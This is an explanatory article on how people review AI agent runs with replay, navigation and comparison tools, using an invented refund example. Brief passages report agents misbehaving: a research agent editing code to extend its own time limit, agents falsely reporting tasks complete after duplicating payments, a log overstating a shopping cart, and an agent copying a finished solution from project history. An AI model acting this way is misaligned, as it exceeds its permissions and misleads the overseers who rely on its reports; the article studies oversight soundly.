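# How people review AI agents with replay and comparison tools

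## What an agent's run leaves for a reviewer to judge

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and one attempt to carry it out, from the request to the agent's final report, is called a run. Agents now write software, analyse laboratory data and deal with customers, often with nobody watching, so the person responsible tends to judge the work afterwards from records. Because these records can be very long, developers have built displays that let a reviewer step through a run, compare it with another or check how the agent arrived at a figure. These displays can only show what the run left behind, and some of that is better evidence than the rest.

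*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as a language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan with tools. A user who delegates a task to an agent also delegates some of the judgement about method, because the agent decides which records to look up, which rule applies and when it has done enough. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap, and most of a reviewer's work is inspecting that gap.

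### The parts of a turn

A run proceeds in turns. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a viewer from IBM Research that shows each turn as a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes a thought, which may call for a tool. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model receives next. Because the model works from all the text accumulated so far, a mistake in the second turn can affect every later one.

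It helps reviewers to divide a turn into five parts. One is the context, which is everything the model received: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier turns. If a shop's refund policy never entered the context, the agent did not read it during the run, even if its later output suggests that it did.

The run also leaves reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts. This text resembles an explanation more than any other part of the record does, and it needs the most caution. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that it can be valuable to an investigator because it may contain a false assumption or even an open statement of an undesirable plan. They also warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action. A reviewer can treat it as a lead, but sensible-looking reasoning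 does not prove that the agent acted for those reasons.

The tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the agent filled in, such as an order number and an amount. The result is what the tool sent back.

The last thing a run may leave is a state change, which is a change in the world outside the agent, such as a deleted file or a payment. The changed system keeps its own record of it. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates this change from everything the agent wrote. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the database contains a reservation. The agent's account can be wrong even in ordinary tasks. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that operated a web browser,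 and one participant used it to order food. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two.

What a reviewer can learn from a record depends on who kept it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the log kept by the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, may be more useful for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may be more useful for understanding the impact of the tool itself. For example, a shop would check the payment service's records to find out whether money left its account.

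A trace is the stored record of all the turns in a run (Desmond and colleagues call it a trajectory, and Anthropic calls it a transcript). Traces grow quickly. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a raw log of 7,230 words.

### An invented refund

In this small, invented run, an agent handles a refund request at an online shop that allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The customer bought the item on 1 March, received it on 7 March and asked for the refund on 4 April.

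| Turn | What the agent does | Tool call | Result | State change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | Open the customer's message | Refund request, 4 April | None |
| 2 | Looks up the order | Find the order by its number | Bought 1 March, delivered 7 March, price $80 | None |
| 3 | Reads the policy | Open the refund policy | Refunds within 30 days of purchase | None |
| 4 | Judges the customer eligible | None | None | None |
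| 5 | Pays the refund | Pay $80 against the order | Payment accepted | $80 moves from the shop to the customer |
| 6 | Reports "eligible, refund issued" | None | None | None |

The agent's report in turn 6 contains a factual claim, "refund issued", and a judgement, "eligible". Anyone with access to the payment records can check the factual claim in a minute. To check the judgement, a reviewer needs the dates, the policy and how the agent combined them in turn 4, the only turn before the report in which no outside system recorded anything.

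Automated checks have the same difficulty. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative test for a support agent that handles refunds. Among other things, the test checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund was processed and stayed within $100, and that the whole exchange took at most ten turns. The invented run would pass all of those checks. Another language model judges whether the agent's response was based on the policy it had fetched, which is the item that bears most directly on whether a refund was due.

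### The reviewer's questions

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems that people and agents have in communicating clearly with each other. Several of them lead to questions for a reviewer: what the user asked for, what the user permitted, what the agent did, what changed, and what the agent assumed.

A reviewer needs to know what an agent was allowed to do as well as what it was asked to do, because an agent can reach a goal in a way nobody allowed. Passi and Singh retell a case from the software company Sakana AI, whose research agent ran into a time limit on its experiments. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. Anthropic describes a less clear case, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking test. The model failed the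 test as written, though by Anthropic's account it had found a better solution for the user. Whether a reviewer should accept such a run depends on what the airline and the customer had each agreed to, which the reviewer can't tell from the final booking.

When asking what the agent changed, a reviewer has to look beyond the change the user wanted. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card, because the card makes the fare cheaper. A reviewer who looks only for the reservation would miss the card. In the refund run, it is likewise worth checking that the agent paid only once and left the rest of the order alone.

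Assumptions are the hardest to see, since an agent often fills a gap without marking it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked an agent to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. It also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents had separate prices. The multiplication was correct, so checking it would not have revealed either assumption.

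### Why the reviewer is looking

How much of this a reviewer needs depends on the decision. Someone accepting or rejecting one output from a finished task wants to quickly find the few facts that decide it, because the agent saves no time if checking takes longer than doing the task by hand. For the refund, a supervisor might need only the order dates, the policy, the agent's working and the payment record.

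A developer who is debugging knows or suspects that something went wrong and wants to find the turn where it started. This requires the full context at that turn, so the IBM viewer also has a mode that displays the raw text the model received. Ezell and colleagues sort failures by the function that broke down: observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. They use these labels to describe visible behaviour and don't claim that agents have minds like ours. An agent that never opened the refund policy needs a different repair from one that opened it and misread it, even if both paid the same wrong refund.

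Choosing between two versions of an agent is a statistical problem, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The 42% matters to a shop that uses an agent to pay refunds, because the shop needs every attempt to succeed. Comparing one run of the old version with one run of the new can suggest why they differ, but it takes many runs of each to find out which is better.

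Incident investigators need more information than other reviewers. Ezell and colleagues ask for the logs of every component, the exact versions of the model and the system, settings such as random seeds, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent's own log can miss some facts. For example, browser snapshots may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Records may also be gone by the time investigators need them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for some business customers.

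### Four displays

Several kinds of display serve these needs. A turn navigator replays a run by stepping the reviewer through its stored trace, without running the agent again, and shows where in the run they are. A comparison viewer sets two or more runs side by side and marks where they differ. A calculation window shows how the agent or the software worked out a figure, score or decision, including the inputs, their sources, the rule and the assumptions. For the refund run, it would open on the word "eligible".

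A summary dashboard shows figures computed over many runs, such as the share of refund requests that the agent approved last month. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight of single outputs from oversight based on aggregate data. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report for one patient, while a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many cases. The dashboard suits the designer because it would show a jump in approved refunds that no single trace could show. But a reviewer cannot tell from it whether this customer should have received the $80.

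### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can err by accepting a faulty run, called a miss, or by rejecting a sound one, called a false alarm. The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

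Missed faults and false alarms should be counted separately because the reviewer who is right more often can be the less useful one. Suppose that 10 out of 100 refund runs are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything is right 90 times but misses every fault. A second reviewer rejects 20 runs, 8 of them faulty. With 2 misses and 12 false alarms, this reviewer is right only 86 times, but most shops would rather employ the second reviewer.

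Signal detection theory also distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell faulty runs from sound ones and how readily they reject runs. The usual measure of the ability, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer rejects and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The second reviewer has a hit rate of 8 in 10 and a false-alarm rate of 12 in 90, which gives a d′ of about 1.95. Someone who rejects runs at random has a d′ of zero, however many they reject. Displays full of warnings may reduce misses simply by making people reject more runs, whether faulty or sound.

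Overreliance is a kind of miss in which the reviewer accepts an agent's output even though the available evidence should have led them to reject it. The participant with the food order could have checked the browser but relied on the log. If only the log had been available, the mistake would still have been a miss, but the records would have been to blame. Better displays might prevent overreliance, but they can't help a reviewer find a fault that left no evidence.

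### What kinds of evidence there are

Descriptions of existing tools, like the one from IBM, show that a display can be built and what it contains, but Desmond and colleagues report no test of whether reviewers find more errors with theirs. Testing this requires experiments in which people judge runs whose faults the researchers already know, so that the researchers can count misses and false alarms. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the last one, every participant used both a standard display and a redesigned one. This design can show that a difference comes from the display, but with twelve people only a large difference would be clear, and the researchers acknowledge the low statistical power.

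Analyses of agent transcripts cover far more runs than any experiment with people could. They can show what agents did and how often particular faults occurred in the sample, as far as the traces recorded them, but not whether a busy reviewer would have noticed. Fieldwork such as Passi and Singh's gets closer to that because it follows people doing real work with incomplete records. It shows which checks they devise, though a study of a single laboratory can't show how often people elsewhere use them. Incident reports document failures with real consequences, sometimes in great detail, but they are a biased sample because they cover only incidents that somebody noticed.

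## What a turn navigator needs to show

A reviewer can read all six turns of the invented refund run on one screen, but most runs are longer. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who build teams of agents. A single task could produce 50 to 100 wordy messages or more, which the developers saved to a text file and read afterwards to find where things had gone wrong. A turn navigator should save them most of that reading. Most navigators also let reviewers go back, and a designer has to be clear about what going back does, because software makers use "replay" for two very different operations.

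### Replay and re-execution

Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents on software tasks, has a command for replay in the sense used so far. According to Bernstein's *Replay & Replay-Filter*, the command displays the recorded events in order, with their original timing. It doesn't repeat or undo the agents' actions on outside services, so it won't resend or delete a Slack message that an agent sent. Events that the software failed to record don't appear, so a run may have had problems that its replay doesn't show.

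Re-execution runs the agent again, and the model may make different choices. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to testing agents on recorded runs, calls this "replay". By default the agent's tool calls go to the live tools, so ZenML warns that replaying a refund call refunds the card again. If a developer replayed a run that refunded an $80 item, just to look at it again, the customer would receive $160 in total.

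Bernstein's command shows the stored events when the user types a run's identifier, but if the user types a task's identifier, it submits that task again as a new one and the agents make fresh calls. A navigator would be safer with two controls for these actions, under different names.

ZenML addresses this by answering tool calls from the recording. When the agent asks to pay $80, the software returns the stored "Payment accepted" and sends nothing to the payment service. This works as long as the agent makes only calls that the recording covers. If a developer rewords the instructions, the agent might refuse the refund and try to write to the customer instead. The recording has no reply for that call, so the developer has to decide whether to stop the re-execution, give the agent a made-up answer or return an error.

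ZenML also tells developers to re-execute a run unchanged before they change anything. If the unchanged attempt goes very differently, the run depends on something that the recording lacks. If it reproduces the original, ZenML says, any difference after a change is due to the change. That claim is too strong for agents that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, if an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts and the recorded run was a success, it will succeed on the unchanged attempt and then fail after a harmless change about 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25).

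### Saved points and repeated payments

ZenML's re-executions start from the beginning. The Microsoft developers complained about having to start over, because agents often made a reasonable plan, carried out the first steps correctly and then got stuck. Testing a fix meant waiting through the correct steps again, and the error might not recur. The developers wanted to be able to return to the last point where the run was going well.

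AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues built in response, saves the state of every agent before it processes each message. A user can pause the run, step through it one message at a time or send the agents a new message. The user can also reset to an earlier message, edit it if needed, and resume from there. For an agent that browses the web, the saved state includes the page's address and the agent's position on the page. It leaves out the page's running scripts and the state of the remote website, which the researchers thought would be cumbersome and probably impossible to restore. A resumed agent therefore starts close to where it was, but perhaps not exactly there.

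In the refund run, a developer might suspect that the policy's wording misled the agent. They could go back to turn 3, change the text to "within 30 days of the purchase date, whatever the delivery date", and resume. The reset removes turns 4 to 6 from the agent's state, but it doesn't bring back the $80. If the agent still judges the customer eligible, it will pay the refund again. Epperson and colleagues note that a reset can't unsend an email either, and suggest that developers add checks before irreversible actions.

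Meta's research platform ARE gets around this by simulating the outside world too. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated phone with apps for email, shopping, calendars and so on, each of which keeps its own data. The interface shows a run as a timeline of time-stamped thoughts, actions and tool responses. A developer can jump back to an earlier event, edit a thought or a tool call, and run the scenario onward to see what would have happened. They can also open the apps to inspect their contents, such as the agent's inbox. Because the apps are simulated, rerunning a scenario doesn't pay a real customer twice. ARE can also connect to real apps, though, and rolling back the simulation would not undo a payment made through one of those.

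Agents also repeat actions when nobody is debugging. None of the 12 major frameworks for building agents surveyed in *ACRFence* (2026) guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how agents handle an action, such as a payment, that times out and may or may not have gone through. Li ran 25,930 test episodes on six simulated services and checked the results against a ledger of what had happened.

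Agents built on the strongest models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying it. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, they duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for agents built on weaker models. But when the first request was still on its way, they produced duplicates in 56% of episodes, because they checked before it took effect, found nothing and sent a second request.

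More careful checking wouldn't have helped. An agent that sees a timeout and an empty list of payments can't tell whether the first request is lost or just late. It has to retry if the request is lost, or the customer never gets the money, so it will also retry if the request is late. Li proves that checking alone can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive.

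An agent can prevent duplicates by attaching an idempotency key to its request, a label that tells the service to carry out requests with the same key only once. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, so a run that resumes from a saved point should reuse the original key. Because Li chose which faults to inject, the percentages don't show how often agents duplicate payments in ordinary use. Reviewers may be more worried that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

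### The refund run in a navigator

Suppose that the payment in turn 5 times out and the agent tries again. The run now has seven turns, and a navigator might present them like this:

| Turn | Mark in the overview | What the reviewer finds on opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | The customer's request of 4 April |
| 2 | Read | Bought 1 March, delivered 7 March |
| 3 | Read | The full refund policy |
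| 4 | Decision, no tool call | The text the model received, and reasoning that counts 28 days from delivery |
| 5 | Payment, error | A request for $80 and a timeout; the payment service's record shows $80 paid |
| 6 | Payment | A second request for $80; the service's record shows another $80 paid |
| 7 | Report | "Eligible, refund issued" |

The overview helps reviewers avoid stopping too early. A reviewer who reads down to the timeout in turn 5 might conclude that no money moved, but the marks show another payment just below. AGDebugger draws each message as a small rectangle in a column, and the user can colour the rectangles by message type, sender or recipient. *Agent ATO* (2026) presents a viewer for coding agents that shows the whole run from left to right. Further rows highlight the steps in which the agent explored, read, wrote or executed something, and leave the rest grey. A similar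 row for payments would make the double refund hard to overlook.

One click should take the reviewer from the overview to the full record of a turn, as in AGDebugger, where clicking a rectangle scrolls to the message. Otherwise, the reviewer may settle for a summary. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted the summaries that agents wrote of their own work and preferred a display based on observable actions. In the refund run, "eligible" is such a summary, and clicking it should take the reviewer to turn 4.

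At turn 4, the reviewer needs to see the context as it was at that moment. The viewer by Desmond and colleagues lists the turns in sequence and shows each part of a turn in its own style. The user can give positive or negative feedback on a single thought or action. That layout is enough for most purposes, but some of what appears earlier on the page may not have been in the model's context. Some agents shorten their own history when it grows too long, and VibeTrace, a viewer by Yan and colleagues, records this as a separate kind of action. If the software had shortened the policy to "refunds within 30 days" before turn 4, the words "of purchase" would have been missing when the agent made its decision. The developer would then need to fix the shortening, because the model would not have misread the policy. The raw mode in the IBM viewer helps catch this.

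Reviewers read less if they can jump to particular kinds of turn, but the software must be able to label each kind reliably. ARE classes every tool as read or write, which is a good start for finding actions with consequences. The label isn't quite enough to find irreversible ones, because creating a calendar entry and sending an email are both writes, and the agent can delete the entry but not recall the email. The tools in Li's sandbox have fuller labels, which include whether an action is destructive and what would compensate for it. A navigator that used these labels could take the reviewer straight to turns 5 and 6.

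An error is easy to mark if a tool returns it. VibeTrace shows failed actions in red, and would presumably flag the timeout in this run. The worse mistake is in turn 4, where the agent counted the days from delivery. The policy counts from purchase, and the request came 34 days after purchase. No tool failed in that turn, so a reviewer who only jumps between red marks will never open it.

Changes of plan can lead to this less obvious kind of error. If the agent had first planned to ask a supervisor about the dates and then dropped the idea, the final report wouldn't show this. Software might find such moments from planning messages or from the amount of reasoning. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run of a video game, a model reasoned more when something new happened.

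A turn navigator should let reviewers jump to abandoned paths because an agent's correction can hide its earlier mistake. The automatic checker in ARE compares the agent's whole sequence of writes with the expected one, so it can detect that an agent first put a calendar event in the wrong place and later moved it to the right one. Li likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. If the agent had reversed the second $80 refund, the shop's balance would look the same as after a single refund, and only the path would show the mistake.

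Users also create abandoned paths when they reset a run. AGDebugger starts a new column at each reset, fades the messages shared with the earlier attempt, and can mark each attempt as passed or failed. VibeTrace draws the new path as a branch from the step where the user intervened. Both tools keep the old path on screen, so reviewers can distinguish the corrected run from what the agent did unaided.

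### Several agents at once

A main agent can start sub-agents that each do part of the task. Suppose one sub-agent looks up the order, another reads the policy, and the main agent pays the refund. The main agent may have received only the words "refund allowed", but a single list would show the policy above the payment, so a reviewer would naturally assume the main agent had read it. Parallel timelines, one for each agent with the messages between them drawn in, would show what information each agent had when it acted.

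Existing tools do some of this. AGDebugger can colour messages by sender but keeps them in one column. VibeTrace makes a separate card for each subtask or sub-agent, and Agentflow, one of the viewers that *AgentGUI* (2026) lists, draws the session as a branching graph. The timelines also need a common clock to show what each agent knew and when. *Agent ATO* shows the order of steps but not how long they took, which is enough for one agent but can't show whether a payment went out before another agent had finished reading the policy.

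### The cost of detail

A navigator that shows all of this can become as tiring to read as the text file it replaced. Magentic-UI lets users collapse groups of steps into summaries and click from an action to its screenshot. In their studies of it, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that a list detailed enough to expose errors was far too much to read, but a summary of the overall process could hide errors in how the agent carried it out.

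The refund run has the same problem on a small scale. A navigator could fold turns 2 to 4 into one line, "Checked eligibility", which would be true but would hide the wrong date. The agent found the order, read the policy and came to a decision, so the process looks sensible in summary and the reviewer has no reason to open the group.

Filters help only if they pick out the right turns. VibeTrace lets users filter steps by running time or by tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which works well for finding steps where an agent got stuck. Turn 4 was short and used few tokens, so these filters could miss it. For a refund agent, it would make more sense to show every payment with the decision that led to it and collapse the rest. A developer looking for the cause of a crash would want to see different turns.

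### Which designs people have tested

Several of these tools, including the IBM viewer, come with demonstrations rather than tests. The evidence for *Agent ATO* is two case studies. Andrews and colleagues report that one part of ARE's interface made people about five times faster at writing test scenarios, but that is a different job from reviewing runs.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people in a two-part study. The study used two web-research tasks that their team of five agents consistently got wrong, one about baseball statistics and the other the earlier question about presidents' birthplaces.

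In the first part, six people each had 15 minutes to examine one failed run with AGDebugger and 15 minutes to examine the other with a reduced version that had no resets or overview. Five preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages and reset the run, but participants described the errors equally well with both. They read for about ten of the 15 minutes before editing anything. So the one direct comparison gave no sign that the overview helps people find errors, although a test with six people could easily miss a real benefit.

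For the second part, eight new people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one task. Two succeeded. The eight made 24 edits in total, and 14 of these added more specific instructions, such as telling the web agent to sort a table before reading the first row. The others simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Others couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the model might have answered differently anyway or might still be following older messages. Participants rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1. They liked these features, but this part had no comparison tool, so it doesn't show whether the features helped them debug better.

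*TraceView* (2026) reports a smaller survey of five researchers who tried a tool that draws runs as graphs of thoughts, actions and results. They found it useful for scanning a run but suggested ways to make the graphs easier to read and navigate.

The best numbers so far come from VibeTrace. Yan and colleagues tested how well 20 people with experience of coding agents could understand runs and locate errors in them. Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace's display, taking 44.0 seconds on average, against 76% and 99.7 seconds with plain logs. But the display combined cards, graphs and red marks, and was compared only with plain logs, so it is unclear which features helped or whether VibeTrace would beat a simpler navigator. Answering a question about a run is also easier than deciding unprompted whether to accept it, because the reviewer knows from the question where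 to look.

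## What a comparison viewer needs to show

A turn navigator shows one run at a time, so the reviewer must already know what a good run looks like. The wrong date in turn 4 of the refund run is easy to overlook, but much easier to notice next to a run in which another version of the agent counted from the purchase date and refused the refund.

People compare runs for several reasons. A developer who has changed an agent wants to compare the old and new versions on the same task. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of a coding agent automatically check the current version against an earlier one and alert the maintainers if it has got worse. Someone checking an agent's reliability might compare repeated runs of a single version. An auditor might compare a run with an expected procedure, such as looking up the order, reading the policy and only then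 paying or refusing.

### Holding the rest equal

A reviewer can credit a difference to the new version only if the two runs were otherwise alike. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, set out a design for a public arena in which two agents attempt the same task and people vote on the results. Both agents receive the same instruction, attachments, tool definitions, step limit and time limit, and they start together on separate, fresh copies of the same desktop. The paper contains no measurements from a working arena, but its list is a good start for a viewer. For the refund agent, these mismatches could mislead a reviewer:

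| What to match | How a mismatch could mislead |
|---|---|
| Task | The second version gets a request dated 30 March, which is within the 30 days |
| Starting state | The first version has already refunded the order, so the second finds nothing to pay |
| Model version | The provider updates the model between the runs, and the new instructions get the credit |
| Instructions | One version's instructions quote the refund policy and the other's don't |
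| Tools | One version's order lookup leaves out the delivery date |
| Permissions | The second version isn't allowed to make payments, so it refuses everybody |

A comparison viewer needs to show where each model was run as well as its name. When Podivilov and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, it scored 67.3 out of 100 for quality on their own machines but 60.6 through an outside provider. Five repeats on their own machines had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Kimi K2.6 came last in their ranking, and they traced this largely to a fault in how the provider's software handled its tool calls.

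ZenML advises developers to change one thing at a time, such as the model or the standing instructions. This isn't always practical, since a new model may need new instructions. When more than one thing changes, the viewer should list every change above the two runs, so that nobody credits the model alone.

Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that tools can return different responses between runs. Small differences in hardware and rounding can also change a model's output, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

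### Finding the first divergence

Highlighting the words that differ between two agent runs, as a word processor does, highlights nearly everything. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt 19 office-style tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order.

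*replay* (2026), a software package from Docker, therefore compares tool calls and ignores the text. It first lists each run's turns in order, inserting any sub-agent's turns at the point where the main agent handed over the work. Then it goes through the two runs turn by turn, checking whether both called the same tools with the same arguments. It stops at the first mismatch, or where one run ends before the other, and reports that turn as the first divergence, because later differences may follow from it. The latest version of Docker's module no longer includes the package, but the method is simple and its weaknesses are useful to know.

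Suppose that a second version of the refund agent counts the days correctly and refuses:

| Turn | Version 1 | Version 2 | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's message | Opens the customer's message | Match |
| 2 | Finds the order | Finds the order | Match |
| 3 | Opens the refund policy | Opens the refund policy | Match |
| 4 | Counts 28 days from delivery, no tool call | Counts 34 days from purchase, no tool call | Match |
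| 5 | Pays $80 | Sends the customer a refusal | First divergence |
| 6 | Reports "eligible, refund issued" | Reports "not eligible, refund refused" | Not compared |

The comparison usefully takes the reviewer to the payment, but the versions already differed in turn 4. Neither called a tool there, so the turn counts as a match. A viewer should therefore show the first detected divergence together with the last decision before it. Docker's package keeps the agent's text for this kind of display but doesn't use it for matching.

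The method would miss the problem if both versions made the same calls. Version 1 might refuse because it had confused this customer with another, and its calls could still be identical to version 2's. The method also ignores tool results. If the order lookup returned different delivery dates to the two versions, their calls would match even though the agents were working from different facts. A second marker at the first difference in what the agents received would catch this difference.

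Harmless reordering causes the opposite problem. If version 2 opened the policy before it looked up the order, the comparison would stop at turn 2 and never reach the payment. Aligning the whole runs would let the comparison continue past the swap. Yagubyan uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of tools into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The two refund runs each make four calls and differ in one, so they score 0.75. If two runs both pay the refund but one opens the policy before looking up the order, they differ by two edits and score 0.5. This score makes the harmless swap look twice as serious as the disagreement about $80, so a viewer shouldn't rank differences by it alone.

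Differences in arguments are harder to judge than differences in tool order. In Yagubyan's runs, the tool order was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, while agreement on the arguments averaged 0.69. Tasks with a stable tool order had a success rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the rest, but variation in the arguments showed no clear link with success. An average can hide the rare variation that matters, so Yagubyan goes too far in calling this variation benign. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" is usually harmless, but paying $800 instead of $80 is not. A viewer could ignore differences in spelling and date format but always mark a different amount or recipient.

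Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps, and suggested monitoring only the first two tool calls. This would be a bad idea for the refund agent, because its versions make identical calls until one of them pays.

### Steps without a counterpart

Any alignment will leave some steps unmatched. Version 2 might ask a supervisor about the dates when version 1 didn't, or use two lookups where version 1 used one. Colouring these steps red could mislead reviewers, because a missing counterpart can mean that the agent took a different route or that the software failed to find the match.

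*ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a tool for comparing mathematical proofs, matches the claims and steps of two proofs and allows one step to correspond to several. A step with no match stays "unresolved" until a person decides that it has no counterpart. When the researchers compared two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that use different methods and filtered out low-confidence matches, only the shared definition and the theorem itself remained linked. This difference doesn't make either proof worse. The demonstration covers just four pairs of proofs, which the researchers checked themselves, but the label "unresolved" would suit agent runs too.

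### Comparing what changed

Comparing state changes avoids much of the trouble with ordering and wording. The payment service shows an $80 payment after version 1's run but none after version 2's, which instead left a refusal in the shop's outbox. The order of the agents' lookups doesn't affect this difference.

The viewer should also list changes that nobody requested, such as a block on the customer's account. One of Podivilov and colleagues' automatic checks fails a run if the agent modified any file outside an allowed list, and a viewer could flag unexpected changes in the same way.

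Reviewers still have to interpret a list of changes. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts judged 100 agent runs using lists of changed database entries. They looked for discrepancies, traced each one to its cause in the run, and checked whether it broke the task's criteria. A viewer can support this by letting reviewers click on a change to open the turn that caused it. Reviewers also need to see the agent's steps, because if the agent paid twice and then reversed one payment, the final balance would be the same as if it had paid once.

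### Why one pair proves little

Suppose the developer runs each version 20 times on the same request. Version 1 wrongly pays in three runs and version 2 in one. Most pairs of runs, one from each version, would show two refusals. The pair in the table above happened to include one of version 1's wrong payments, so it made the versions look far more different than they are.

Three bad runs against one may not reflect a real difference either. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the version made no difference. If the 40 runs were divided at random into two groups of 20, the four bad ones would split two and two about 40% of the time. Every other split is at least as uneven as three and one, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.6. The same rates with 100 runs per version, 15 bad against 5, would give a p-value of about 0.03.

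The repeated runs in *AgentLens* show how misleading it can be to compare just two runs. Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Their counts imply that two randomly chosen runs of this unchanged agent would have different pass/fail outcomes in about a quarter of the cases. A developer who saw such a pair labelled "old" and "new" would probably look for a cause that didn't exist.

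*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found similar variation in 8,000 runs on questions that require several searches. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Ranking the models from single runs put them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

A viewer should therefore put the selected pair in the context of all the runs. For the two refund agents it might show this:

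| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Wrongly paid | 3 | 1 |
| Error rate, with 95% interval | 15% (3% to 38%) | 5% (0.1% to 25%) |
| Refused after reading the policy | 15 | 14 |
| Refused without reading the policy | 2 | 5 |

The intervals overlap so much that the developer can't tell which version makes fewer mistakes, and even a version with no errors in 20 runs could have an error rate well above zero. The last two rows show the spread of behaviour. Version 2 skipped the policy in five runs and still gave the right answer, but it might get the answer wrong for the next customer. The difference between five runs and two could be chance, but it gives the developer specific runs to read.

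Twenty attempts at one request also reveal little about how an agent handles other requests, so a shop would want to test many different cases. Consistent results can still be wrong. Mehta found that agents were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. A refund agent that always counted from delivery would look dependable even if the policy counted from a different date.

### Hodoscope

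With thousands of runs, nobody can read them all to choose the rows of such a table. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding unusual behaviour that nobody has specified in advance. Software that flags known faults can miss new ones. In one of the paper's tests, an agent searched a project's history for the finished solution, and a language model acting as judge classified this as routine. It flagged the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

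Hodoscope splits each run into actions, one per tool call. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out file names and other task details so that the same behaviour in different projects gets nearly the same summary. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar lists. Hodoscope then reduces each list to a point on a two-dimensional map, so that each point represents one action.

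The reviewer divides the runs into groups, for example by model. Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups. Areas where the chosen group is overrepresented appear in red. The reviewer clicks on points in a red area, reads the original tool calls and decides whether anything is wrong. For reviewers who prefer a list, the tool can suggest an order that favours distinctive actions and avoids showing several similar ones in a row.

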